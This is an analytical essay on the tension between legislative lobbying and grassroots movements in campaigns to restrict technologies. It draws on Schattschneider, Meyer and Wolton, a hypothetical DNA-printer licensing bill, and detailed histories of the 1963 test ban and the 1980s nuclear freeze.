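# How legislative lobbying and grassroots movements can undermine each other in campaigns to restrict powerful technologies

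## The two routes to restricting a technology and what each needs

Campaigns to restrict a dangerous technology try to get a government to ban it, license it, limit who may use it, or pause its development. Since 1945, such campaigns have targeted nuclear weapons, tobacco, pesticides, guns, human cloning and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They usually follow two routes. In an insider strategy, campaigners seek change through legislators and officials, and negotiate the text of particular bills. In an outsider strategy, they organise the public to press those decision-makers through protest, petitions, local campaigns and votes. A campaign has a grassroots movement when many ordinary people, most of them unpaid, keep up this pressure in many places.

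Lobbying and grassroots movements can damage each other even though they have the same goal. A lobbyist may accept a bill that grants only some of the campaign's demands, then find that the movement's supporters have stopped campaigning. Or a movement may hold out for everything it demands and block the only bill that could have passed.

One organisation can follow both strategies. In October 2010 Greenpeace activists climbed the flagpoles outside the European Parliament to influence a coming directive on radioactive waste, and Greenpeace also met EU officials about it in private. The nuclear industry's association, FORATOM, kept almost entirely to private contact. Any group can choose to lobby, but its influence also depends on its status with officials, who decide whose lobbying counts. *Interest Groups and Public Policy* (Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin, 1994) identified a divide in Britain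 between the relatively few groups with a privileged place in government consultations and the larger number without one.

### A bill on the inside route

Suppose a few companies have begun to sell a benchtop machine that prints long stretches of DNA. Some biologists fear that a buyer could use it to make a dangerous virus, and a campaign wants Congress to ban sales to anyone without a federal licence.

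The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the next steps. Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so the lobbyists first need a sponsor. The bill then goes to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can pursue, and the chair picks the few that will get formal attention. The committee may hold a hearing at which agencies, manufacturers and citizens' groups testify. The key step is the markup, a meeting where committee members propose and vote on amendments, which can replace the entire text. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority to support the result, so much of the bargaining has to happen earlier. In the DNA case, one member might want an exemption for universities and another a licence that lasts ten years. The lobbyists have to know quickly which of these changes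 would make the bill ineffective and which they could accept.

A bill that clears committee may still never reach a vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide whether it does. They can use a fast procedure that allows forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote, or they can have the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of thirteen seats, set terms for considering the bill. In the Senate, a simple majority cannot end debate on most questions, so supporters usually need sixty of the hundred senators. Senators can also offer amendments unrelated to the bill's subject in most cases. Both chambers must then agree to identical text, sometimes by negotiating a compromise in a conference committee. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress rarely overrides a veto, so it typically has to accommodate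 the president's position beforehand. If the bill does not complete every step within a single two-year Congress, supporters must start again with a new bill.

Most of what lobbyists need follows from the fact that someone at each of these points can say no, and can therefore ask for something. Lobbyists need access because the chair decides long before any public vote. They need technical detail because a badly drafted exemption can leave the rule with little effect. They need trust and, while talks last, secrecy, because a senator can withdraw an offer more easily if she hasn't had to defend it in public. Above all, they need freedom to concede, because a negotiator who can only repeat the opening demand has nothing to offer in exchange for the sixtieth vote.

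### The same restriction on the outside route

Organisers on the outside route start by recruiting people rather than drafting a bill. In the imaginary case, they might recruit first in a town where a manufacturer plans a factory, then help local groups form elsewhere. A city council could then pass a resolution, and two states could enact licensing laws stricter than any bill before Congress. As volunteers ask every House candidate for their position, a member who won his last race by two thousand votes might start paying attention to the issue.

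*How to Save the World*, Meyer's study of citizen campaigns on nuclear weapons, describes anti-nuclear campaigners who went to city councils and state legislatures, organised referenda and endorsed candidates. They also marched, blocked railway tracks and refused to pay taxes. Meyer treats each tactic as a message to several audiences. A good one encourages allies, recruits bystanders and warns the authorities that more action is possible.

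A grassroots campaign needs a demand short enough for a placard. The simplest, Meyer observes, is "No", and popular campaigns often falter when they try to add details. It also helps to have an opponent people can name, since few will volunteer to oppose something as technical as a licensing interval. The movement needs a sense of urgency too, which organisers have limited control over. Meyer finds that shifts in politics and policy explain more of the rise and fall of anti-nuclear protest than the campaigners' own innovations do. In 2023, activists marched to a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary and while a big-budget film about Robert Oppenheimer was in cinemas, but photographs show only a couple of dozen people.

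Finally, a movement needs its goals to stay the same. A shared demand holds a coalition together, even though its members often want different things. Some supporters of the DNA licence would be content with background checks, while others want to get rid of the machines. Both groups can march for "No licence, no sale", but if the movement revises that demand, they will find out that they disagree.

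### Where the routes collide

The needs of the two routes conflict in fairly predictable ways. A lobbyist needs freedom to make concessions, but to a volunteer that means he can give away what she joined for. If he trades a university exemption for two votes, he cannot explain the trade during the talks, so members learn of it from the finished text. If the movement limits what he can concede to prevent this, the committee chair may negotiate with somebody else. The company that organisers have made the symbol of the problem may also be the one whose acquiescence would win over the last few senators.

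Successful lobbying can also cause friction with grassroots movements. To get a bill passed, its supporters have to present it as a serious answer to the problem, and the public may believe them. Meyer argues that mass concern declines when political institutions appear able to manage the danger, whether or not they have removed it, so official responsiveness makes further mobilisation harder.

*Lobbying, Inside Out* (Wolton 2016) formally models a politician choosing how broad a reform to propose, with one interest group on her side and one against. Either group can spend money on inside lobbying, which affects the content of the bill, or on outside lobbying, which mobilises the public and affects whether the bill survives. A well-funded pro-reform group saves its money for outside lobbying, and the politician, expecting that help, proposes a broad reform. A pro-reform group that is unwilling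 to fight in public lobbies inside instead. This credibly signals that it will not give her much public support, so she compromises on a narrower bill that she can pass without much help.

Wolton treats reformers as a single group with one budget, but real campaigns are seldom organised that way. When the lobbyists and the movement are separate organisations, a senator may receive an offer to settle from one and a promise to fight from the other in the same week, and has to guess which organisation voters support.

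### Who gains from a bigger fight

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic account of why people bring the public into a dispute. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, Schattschneider (1957) argued that Harry's arrival in a dispute between Tom and Dick changes the conflict whatever Harry does, and that "every addition to the number of participants changes the conflict". Anyone who can keep a dispute narrow enough can know the balance of forces, and so the result, in advance. The winning side therefore wants privacy, while the losing side has reason to appeal to public authority and a wider audience, a process he called the socialisation of conflict.

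In Meyer's reading of the history of nuclear protest, experts who believe that officials will hear them out tend to work through official channels. When they start losing, they turn to the public, which he thinks suggests "less faith in democracy than desperation", since mobilising people is slow, messy and uncertain.

The groups with most to gain from a bigger fight are those that are losing in committee but ahead in public opinion. Kollman interviewed more than ninety interest group leaders and policymakers in the United States for *Outside Lobbying* and concluded that leaders most often go public when they think their position is already popular. De Bruycker and Beyers (2018), in *Lobbying strategies and success*, combined media analysis with over 200 interviews about 78 EU policy proposals. They found that outside lobbying was not inherently more or less successful than inside lobbying,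 but that it worked when the lobbyist's position had popular endorsement in media debates and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition. De Bruycker (2016), in *David and Goliath in Brussels*, adds that groups with unpopular positions generally do better behind the scenes.

This also suggests that insiders will want outsiders involved when they are losing. While the chair is ignoring the DNA bill, a thousand letters from the chair's district help the bill's lobbyists. Outside pressure also helps when a bill is a few votes short in the Senate. But once the chair has agreed to a markup and is trading clauses, the lobbyists are no longer losing, and new participants threaten a balance that took months to arrange. The lobbyists also can't send away the volunteers they called in during the spring, who still have their own views in the autumn.

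As a conflict draws in more people, it may also become a conflict about something else. Schattschneider thought the greatest hazard to any conflict was that bigger, often irrelevant ones would compete with it for the public's attention and loyalty. Meyer notes that in today's polarised American politics, winning one party's support probably means opposition from the other. A proposal to license DNA printers could then pass or fail because of who had endorsed it.

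### What is different about powerful technologies

Most of this would apply to a campaign over school funding. Powerful technologies make several of the difficulties worse.

First, a handful of firms often dominate the industry, and they have a large stake in each clause and the money to defend it. The benefits of a restriction are spread thinly over people who may never know it protected them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a pro-AI network of super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit on elections, launched with more than $100 million. AI safety advocates, who long worked mostly behind the scenes, are divided over whether to build a mass movement.

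Expertise is scarce as well, and much of it belongs to the people who build or manage the technology. Meyer writes that nuclear policy is, most of the time, left to an "atomic priesthood". Insiders can draw on that authority, and some of the most effective early critics of the bomb were scientists who had helped to design it. But a movement led by experts has to persuade non-experts that they, too, are entitled to an opinion. Meyer quotes the columnist Russell Baker, who wrote in 1982 that people grow sceptical of economists when an economic theory puts them out of work, but nobody would survive to grow sceptical of nuclear strategists if they turned out to be wrong.

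Baker's joke reflects the difficulty of organising against harm that is uncertain and in the future. When a factory poisons a river, the people it harms have an immediate reason to oppose it. Organisers campaigning against a machine that might one day help somebody make a virus have to build a sense of urgency themselves or wait for an accident. Lobbyists can work with uncertainty more easily, by asking for reporting rules or further study, but such half-measures can make a danger look managed.

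Rules for a fast-moving technology also go out of date. A licence requirement for machines above a certain printing length may be useless three years later, when smaller machines do the same job. A weak bill therefore does more harm, because Congress may not return to the subject in time. It also matters a great deal who else is allowed to act in the meantime.

### Floors, ceilings and preemption

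In the United States, the other governments that could regulate a technology are usually the states and cities. Preemption bars a lower level of government from making or enforcing its own rules on a subject because a higher level has acted. Federal preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. As the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains, Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication, through a statute's structure and purpose.

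Mermin (2009), in *Preemption*, a guide for public health workers, distinguishes two forms of preemption. A floor sets a minimum that states may exceed. The Clean Water Act, for example, lets states set stronger pollution standards but not weaker ones. A ceiling forbids states to go further than the federal rules. Under the federal pesticide law, a state cannot require the word "poison" in red letters on a label unless the federal rules require the same. For decades, another ceiling stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

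Congress can also displace state rules without setting any federal standard, a possibility that the law review article *Null Preemption* (2010) treats as a gap in the usual discussion of floors and ceilings. A moratorium, or temporary halt, on state laws about a technology can work this way. "Moratorium" can also refer to a halt on the technology itself, which is nearly the opposite.

Industry tends to prefer ceilings and public health advocates tend to prefer floors or no preemption, though Mermin records exceptions. Some advocates would rather fight one federal battle than fifty state ones. Businesses argue that a single standard spares them fifty different laws, but sceptics reply that companies often make this complaint when only one or two states have acted. Buzbee (2007) argues in *Asymmetrical Regulation* that a floor leaves other governments and the courts room to correct a mistake,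 while a ceiling puts the whole decision in one institution and can freeze an outdated rule in place. This is a reason to treat the two forms differently for technologies that change quickly.

The two routes can conflict most directly over preemption. In the imaginary case, the manufacturers might accept a federal licence in return for a ceiling on how strict state laws can be. The lobbyists would be giving up the two state laws that the movement won and its chance to win more. Schattschneider wrote that one of the surest ways to check a conflict is "simply to provide no arena for it", and a federal ceiling removes all fifty states as arenas for winning stricter rules.

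### How far anyone can judge influence

Much of the evidence on these questions is case history, and most of it comes from the United States, where most bills need sixty votes in the Senate and fifty state legislatures pass their own laws. Some of the obstacles will be different elsewhere. The European studies help, but they measure who got what they wanted on a given proposal, not whether a movement survived the result.

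Nobody can rerun a case without the protest, or with a tougher negotiator, and the participants' accounts are a poor substitute. Meyer warns that officials rarely credit protesters, especially on national security, and prefer to present a policy change as their own achievement, sometimes made in spite of the activists. He therefore puts little weight on elite interviews and memoirs. Movement leaders also have an interest in defending their own accounts, and a lobbyist and an organiser who worked on the same bill can each honestly remember having made the difference.

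What counts as winning is often unclear. Some opponents of antiballistic missiles, weapons meant to shoot down other missiles, wanted to preserve nuclear deterrence. Others saw the campaign as a step towards ending the arms race. The treaty that strictly limited such systems gave the first group roughly what it wanted, but the second still had most of its work to do. Accounts of a campaign can also mislead by starting too late. The familiar story of the Voting Rights Act starts with the 1965 protest at Selma and ends with the signing of the law, leaving out the bus boycott of the 1950s and nearly twenty years of court cases before that.

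Wolton adds that a group opposing reform may get its way merely because a politician expects it to mobilise the public. If the threat works, the group never has to carry it out, and researchers would find no spending or campaign to count, even with better archives. They can observe only the threats that failed, so the record probably understates how often opponents weakened a bill before it became public.

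Meyer infers a movement's influence from policy changes that are hard to explain without it. He argues that the United States built fewer B-1 bombers and MX missiles than planners had proposed, and built them more slowly, partly because of campaigns to abolish them. Deciding how much of the shortfall was due to the campaigns, rather than to cost or engineering, still requires judgement.

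## How partial victories weaken a movement: nuclear testing and the nuclear freeze

Americans have twice built a mass movement against nuclear weapons around one short demand, won part of it, and then seen the movement shrink. In the late 1950s they demanded an end to nuclear testing. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop some kinds of test, but the American government continued other tests. In the early 1980s the demand was for a freeze on the arms race. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution in favour of a freeze in 1983, but the government kept building missiles.

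Demobilisation is the loss of a movement's participants, money and public attention. A partial victory might cause it as follows. A simple demand spreads because people who disagree about much else can all support it. Once it is popular, politicians adopt it, some from conviction and some because they face an election. They then soften the text to win votes from colleagues who like the slogan better than the policy. The softened version passes, or leaders sign a treaty, and newspapers report that the government has acted. The danger now seems under control and the next march less urgent, so volunteers and donors turn to other things.

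Finally, Meyer claims that when officials respond to a movement, further mobilisation becomes harder. He offers this as an alternative to the idea that the public simply tires of issues. If fatigue were the cause, a movement would fade on much the same schedule whatever officials did. In Meyer's account, a concession can make it fade sooner.

Supporters who leave a campaign after a concession may have got what they wanted, or they may mistakenly think they have. The campaign has more reason to regret losing the mistaken ones, but outsiders can't tell the two groups apart.

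### The test ban and the tests that continued

A nuclear explosion above ground throws up radioactive dust, which comes down as fallout, often far away. By the late 1950s, scientists were finding strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bone much as it stores calcium, in milk and in children's teeth. Campaigners against testing could therefore point to a harm already reaching ordinary households, which most antinuclear campaigns cannot do. The best-known American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), formed in 1957.

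The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space, according to the Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (1994). Underground tests remained legal. The treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, would not support it without assurances. They wanted an energetic programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better detection of Soviet tests. President Kennedy agreed, promising to continue underground testing in order to win support for the ban, and the Senate consented in September by 80 votes to 19.

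The government kept that promise. The official *Announced United States Nuclear Tests* lists 16 tests in 1951 and 10 in 1952, but 29 in 1969 and 30 in 1970. Of the 824 purely American tests on the list, 609 took place underground, most of them after the treaty, 210 in the atmosphere and five underwater. These figures are minimums, because the government kept some tests secret. *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) counts 1,051 tests, about two hundred more than the announced total including joint tests with Britain.

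Meyer writes that the number of tests increased after ratification. That is true compared with most earlier years, but not with 1958 or 1962, when the government hurried tests through before and after a three-year pause. It carried out nearly a hundred tests in 1962 and never came close to that number again. It is safer to say that the treaty moved testing underground and left the weapons programme largely intact. Meyer also argues that arms control agreements have helped protect the arms race from political movements, because leaders can credibly say that they are pursuing the protesters' aims by negotiation.

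SANE survived, but within two years it was putting much of its effort into opposing the Vietnam War. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which doctors had founded in 1961, faded until campaigners revived it around the end of the 1970s. In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the historian Henry Maar describes the American antinuclear organisations as "long dormant" by the time President Reagan decided to produce neutron bombs in 1981.

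This fits Meyer's account, although Vietnam makes it hard to tell how much of the decline the treaty caused. A peace movement facing a ground war would probably have changed its priorities whatever had happened to testing. But a parent who had joined because she was worried about fallout in milk got most of what she wanted in 1963, and had no particular reason to keep marching against underground tests in Nevada. Pacifists who had seen the test ban as the first step towards disarmament still lost her support, because the treaty had removed the part of the problem that drew people like her to the movement.

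### A demand that fitted on a ballot

The freeze began as an attempt to find a demand that most Americans would accept. In late 1979 several peace groups were promoting a unilateral American moratorium on producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that if they made the halt mutual, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree". Her proposal, published in April 1980, was for both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Meyer sees the mutual condition as an answer to officials who had countered earlier movements by shifting the public's fear from nuclear war to a nuclear-armed opponent.

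In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner recounts that Forsberg and a colleague drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. They would win over the peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the public in middle America, and only then enter electoral politics. Enthusiasts in western Massachusetts moved faster and put a freeze on the local ballot in November 1980. It passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Maar adds that Reagan carried 33 of the communities that voted, 30 of which also backed the freeze.

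Over the next two years volunteers took the same question to town meetings, churches, unions and city councils. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings supported a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people gathered in New York for the largest political rally the country had seen, and Forsberg told them that until the arms race stopped "we will not go home and be quiet". That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties, together covering about a third of the electorate. Nine of the states and all but three of the local electorates approved it. More than eleven million people voted for the freeze, according to *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983).

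These votes could not bind the president or the Soviet government, but they gave volunteers in Vermont something to do about nuclear war and showed members of Congress fairly exactly how many supporters the freeze had in their districts.

### Borrowing the word "freeze"

Maar found in the Reagan Library's files that the White House had watched all this closely. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Red Cavaney, another official, warned in a memo of 16 April that the movement was gaining momentum. He thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise completely and advised against deriding people whose beliefs might have moral roots. He proposed a working group to discuss the issue's complexities through the media and friendly think tanks.

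James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, was blunter. He argued that unless the administration adopted the "freeze language", it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement". Co-optation happens when opponents or officials adopt a movement's language or bring in its leaders while giving up little of substance, and officials rarely recommend it by name.

On 10 March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution calling for a nuclear freeze followed by reductions. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner then offered a rival resolution under which the two sides would first reduce their forces to equal levels and then freeze them. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, Reagan rejected an immediate freeze on the grounds that the Soviet Union was ahead, and embraced the Jackson-Warner version. That version allowed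 both sides to keep adding new weapons until they had completed the difficult negotiations over reductions, whereas the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution would have stopped new weapons before those negotiations began.

The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favour. On 5 August 1982 the full House rejected it by 204 to 202. After heavy pressure from the White House, members approved a version that put reductions first. The Congressional Research Service (1982) described this version as similar to a proposal Reagan had endorsed. Members who voted for it could still truthfully tell their constituents that they had voted for a freeze.

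The memos are evidence of what some aides wanted, but the administration was not consistent. In April 1982 Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters that he was with them. By November he was claiming that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign, a claim the FBI's findings did not support. Officials also campaigned against the state referendums and lost nearly all of them. Adopting the movement's language seems to have worked better in Congress, where it came with an alternative that members could vote for.

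### How the House resolution lost its force

The resolution's sponsors softened the demand before its opponents did. Forsberg had asked the two governments to halt, but under the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution they were to "decide when and how to achieve" a halt. Maar, following the peace activist and scholar David Cortright, treats these words as a sign of how far the final legislation fell short of activists' hopes, but they already appear in the original text, which the National Academies prints. The sponsors probably needed similar wording, since Congress cannot dictate the timing of a treaty with another country. Still, it let members support a new missile now and a freeze at some later date.

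The November elections strengthened the sponsors' position. Freeze supporters claimed a net gain of 20 to 30 House seats, and when the resolution returned in 1983, almost everyone expected it to pass. Its opponents therefore tried to delay it and to attach so many amendments that the simple idea would disappear. Debate took 42 hours over six days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. In April the Democratic leaders won a 214 to 194 vote to shorten the debate, which disposed of about forty pending amendments at once, according to the Associated Press' *Nuclear freeze nears a final vote in House* (1983). Many other amendments passed.

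A summary in the roll-call database Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, shows how much they changed. Nothing in the resolution would prevent the "modernization and deployment" of American weapons before the two countries had ratified an agreement. The United States could still put new missiles in Europe under an earlier NATO decision. Any eventual freeze would allow old weapons to be replaced one for one by others of the same type. The House was therefore asking for a freeze while accepting, at least until the talks succeeded, the weapons that a freeze was supposed to stop.

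Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, proposed the last important change. Under his amendment, any freeze would lapse unless the two sides followed it with reductions "within a reasonable, specified period of time", and the negotiators would choose that period. Having won this change, the opponents let the resolution come to a vote, and it passed by 278 to 149 on 4 May 1983.

Both sides claimed victory, with some reason. Supporters had kept the freeze first and reductions second, an order they had lost by two votes the year before. Bob Michel, the Republican leader, told the House that "the pure 'freeze' has lost" and compared the resolution to fifty pounds of jello. Reagan welcomed the Levitas amendment but called the rest of the resolution ambiguous and inconsistent and refused to support it (Reagan Library, 1983). In October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the Kennedy-Hatfield freeze aside.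 Its sponsors had expected to lose and mainly wanted every senator on record before the election year.

### Twenty days later

The MX was a new intercontinental missile with ten warheads that could each strike a different target. Forsberg's freeze would have stopped it. According to *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, Edward Markey, one of the resolution's sponsors, had told Reagan's supporters during the House debate that they were welcome to want the MX and other first-strike weapons, but "We don't want to build them". On 24 May the House approved money for the MX by 239 to 186, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*. Roach and Tullos put the start-up costs, for flight tests and work on how to base the missile, at $625 million.

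The totals show that many members voted for both. The House has 435 seats, so with 278 votes for the freeze and 239 for the MX, at least 82 members must have supported both, assuming that no seat changed hands in the three weeks between the votes. That is nearly a third of those who voted for the freeze, and the true number could be much higher. In the South, where 46 of 116 members supported the freeze and 98 supported the MX, at least 28 must have supported both.

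Maar concludes that Congress's allegiance to the freeze was more rhetorical than meaningful. This seems fair for those 82 or more members, though Roach and Tullos report that Representative Albert Gore and Senator Sam Nunn defended the MX as a bargaining chip with the Russians and promised to hold Reagan to a more flexible position in the arms talks in exchange for their votes. Leslie Dunbar of the Fund for Peace called such deals "a compromise between them and them" when speaking to Southern activists.

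The freeze vote may have made the MX vote possible by giving members something to show their constituents first. In December 1982 the House had voted 245 to 176 to delete all $988 million for the missile, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751*. By May it had reversed its position, even though the elections had brought in more supporters of the freeze. But a presidential commission had meanwhile recommended the MX as part of a wider package, which gave wavering Democrats a separate reason to switch. Any political cover the freeze vote provided was limited. By July the missile's margin had fallen to 220 to 207, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983), and Congress later limited how many the air force could deploy.

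The MX vote also shows how little the movement could have won by refusing to compromise. Only 186 members opposed the missile. Even if all of them sincerely supported the freeze, they were more than thirty votes short of a majority in the full House. A binding measure to stop the MX would very likely have failed that spring, so although the amendments weakened the text, they very likely did not displace a stronger one that was about to pass.

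### After the vote

Activists soon saw the problem. At a strategy meeting in Fort Worth in June 1983, some wanted to oppose funds for every new weapon until a freeze was in place, under the slogan "no freeze, no funds". Randy Kehler, the campaign's national coordinator, worried that fighting particular weapons would lose the popular appeal of a freeze that covered all of them. He also doubted that such victories would last. A cancelled weapon could return, as the B-1 bomber had, or give way to a more dangerous one, and the repeated fights could wear out the campaign's supporters.

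In December the campaign's national conference chose the harder line anyway. It would ask Congress to suspend funding for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, provided the Soviet Union stopped too. Members could no longer support the freeze and still vote for the MX, and the National Academies reports that the number of supporters in Congress fell as a result. Kehler's objection had been about the public, but it also applied to Congress, where the majority had depended on the vagueness that let politicians claim credit for supporting the freeze without committing to much.

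By then members of Congress could also appear concerned about nuclear weapons by supporting the build-down, a proposal for the United States to retire two old warheads for each new one it deployed. Charles Percy, one of its Senate sponsors, acknowledged that, like the freeze, it benefited from being easy for the public to understand. Roach and Tullos called it a fraud because the remaining weapons would be more accurate and better suited to a first strike. Some senators saw it as a real compromise between a one-sided administration proposal and a flawed freeze. By the spring of 1984, the freeze had become one of several arms control proposals in Congress.

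### Why the movement shrank

There is little sign that activity dropped in the second half of 1983, as it should have if the House vote had led supporters to leave. The AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions, had declined to endorse California's freeze measure in 1982 but endorsed a freeze in October 1983. By November more than 370 city councils had done the same. In December the campaign still had organisations in two-thirds of congressional districts. Wittner writes that media coverage fell sharply after 1983 and that the movement dropped out of sight only in the late 1980s. Neither he nor Maar gives yearly figures for members or donations, so the step in which participants and donors leave is the hardest to put a date on.

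The public did not change its mind about the proposal that year either. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour of a freeze and 20 per cent against, almost exactly as in 1982. A movement can lose volunteers while keeping public support, since agreeing with a pollster takes little effort. Any explanation of the decline therefore has to show why people stopped acting, and the House resolution is one of several proposed explanations.

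Maar gives most weight to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against incoming missiles, which he announced in March 1983 in the middle of the House debate. Some of its supporters had hoped it would weaken the freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to Reagan the previous summer as "a uniquely effective reply" to the freeze, and Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation boasted that a similar scheme would turn the movement "inside out". The plan let Reagan promise an end to the nuclear threat without giving up any missiles. Yet the House passed the freeze six weeks after the announcement, and the polls barely moved, so the plan's effect was neither quick nor obvious. The freeze activist Pam Solo saw it as a way to take over the movement's moral ground. On that reading, the plan was, like Cicconi's memo, an example of co-optation,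 this time by the president rather than Congress.

Resumed arms talks fit the timing of the movement's decline less well. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks opened in June 1982, the same month as the New York rally, and the movement had its best election results five months later. Many observers thought the administration had designed its proposals to fail, so the talks may not have reassured people who followed them closely. The Soviets walked out late in 1983. If negotiations had calmed the public, their collapse should have brought people back to the streets in 1984. Reagan's change of tone is a more plausible explanation. That year he replaced talk of an "evil empire" with a story about an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering with an American one.

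Events outside Washington mattered too. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a passenger plane that had strayed off course. A mutual freeze requires some confidence in the other side, and Maar thinks support began to decline after the attack. The yearly polling averages seem to conflict with this, but they could easily hide a drop in the last months of the year.

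In 1984, the Democrats put a freeze in their platform, and the freeze campaign set up a political arm, Freeze Voter '84, to help defeat Reagan. Its activists split between Jesse Jackson and the eventual nominee, Walter Mondale, who did not make arms control a defining issue. Reagan won easily, which left the movement's main demand tied to the losing party. The movement's own plan also ran only to 1984.

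The campaign itself may have caused some of the damage. In California, where the freeze won by 52 per cent to 48 in 1982, organisers spent about $2 million on advertisements, and the businessman Harold Willens ran much of the effort from Los Angeles. An activist complained afterwards that the money had not built a local network that could produce a hundred letters at short notice. A campaign that wins votes through television recruits few people who will protest when Congress funds a missile six months later.

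The evidence is stronger for the early steps of this sequence than for the later ones. Politicians adopted the demand, the resolution's text lost most of its force, and many members voted for both the freeze and the missile. It is doubtful that the resolution itself then persuaded many activists that they could stop. If anything reassured the wider public, it was probably the president's new language, which reached far more people than a resolution that even its sponsors struggled to explain.

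### Influence after the resolution failed

Wittner thinks the campaign was much more successful than its record in Congress suggests. Officials were afraid of it. David Gergen, then the White House communications director, recalled that many of his colleagues saw the campaign as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's military plans. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, said he and his colleagues had feared its effect on Congress and the 1984 election. These admissions are some evidence of the campaign's influence because, as Meyer warns, officials rarely give protesters credit.

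There is also some evidence that fear of the movement changed policy. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan startled George Shultz, his secretary of state, by telling him that if "arms control remains an issue" he might go to see the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark ties the idea directly to domestic pressure, at a time when the House resolution was about to fail in the Senate.

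Meyer and Wittner both link the movement to the end of the Cold War. Meyer argues that it pushed Reagan to restore arms control, which allowed Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in Moscow in 1985, to continue his reforms. Wittner adds that Gorbachev met Western peace campaigners often, adopted some of their ideas, and followed their advice when he agreed to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. Once the United States halted testing in 1992, the two sides had stopped most of what Forsberg had wanted to freeze.

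Other historians credit Reagan himself, whom they portray as a sincere opponent of nuclear weapons long before the protests. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a president who opposed nuclear weapons might still need a political reason to act. Wittner's argument is weakest on Gorbachev. Without a Soviet leader willing to make large concessions, the same movement and the same president might have changed only American rhetoric, and no American campaign brought Gorbachev to power. Wittner therefore gives the freeze too much credit in claiming that it had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, though it probably deserves some for the change in Reagan's position before 1985.

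Meyer advises organisers to claim modest achievements as victories, because movements almost never get what they demand. But his own theory suggests that announcing a victory also gives supporters a reason to stop participating. He does not resolve this problem, saying only that movements have to find ways to last through the years when few people are interested. The freeze campaign did so by merging with SANE in 1987. The combined organisation, now called Peace Action, took on a much wider range of issues than a freeze, and Wittner describes it as the largest grassroots peace and disarmament group in the United States.

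## Lobbying and election money without an organised membership

The California freeze campaign won its ballot measure through advertising but built no local network to use afterwards. Lobbying organisations can also end up without a local network, even if nobody planned it that way.

A campaign to license DNA printers might begin with four people and a grant. Committee staff keep asking for technical analysis, so the group hires a biologist, a lawyer and two lobbyists. It has to pay their salaries every month, whether or not the bill is moving, so it also hires a fundraiser, who finds that letters to a hundred thousand sympathetic strangers raise more money than meetings in church halls. The people who reply become "members", who give forty dollars a year and receive a newsletter but have never met one another. The organisation can do its daily work without them. But when the bill is two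 votes short and a senator from Ohio asks who in her state would mind if she voted against it, the group has no organised members there to point to.

The political scientist Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, describes a similar change in the large American environmental groups. After Congress passed the main pollution laws of the 1970s, the groups hired scientists, lawyers and lobbyists to press the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to enforce them. During the Reagan years they gained hundreds of thousands of supporters through mass mailings about threats to those laws. For a long time the groups were good at defending what they had won, and they had little reason to work differently while friendly members of Congress from both parties took their calls.

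### The case against building organisations

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward thought that the obvious remedy, building a membership with local chapters, was often a mistake. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they studied the unemployed and industrial workers of the 1930s, the civil rights movement and the welfare rights movement. They argued that poor people win concessions through disruption, such as strikes, sit-ins and rent refusals, which they can do only for short periods. Organisers who spend those periods signing up members and electing officers draw people away from disruption just when it is working. The new organisation also needs money and recognition, which officials and wealthy patrons will supply while they fear unrest, but they lose interest when it dies down.

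Piven and Cloward had taken part in the last of these movements. They wanted organisers to help as many poor families as possible claim the welfare benefits they were owed, to overload the system and force the government to reform it. The National Welfare Rights Organization instead recruited dues-paying members into local groups, and its leaders spent more and more of their time lobbying in Washington. The organisation was bankrupt by the mid-1970s.

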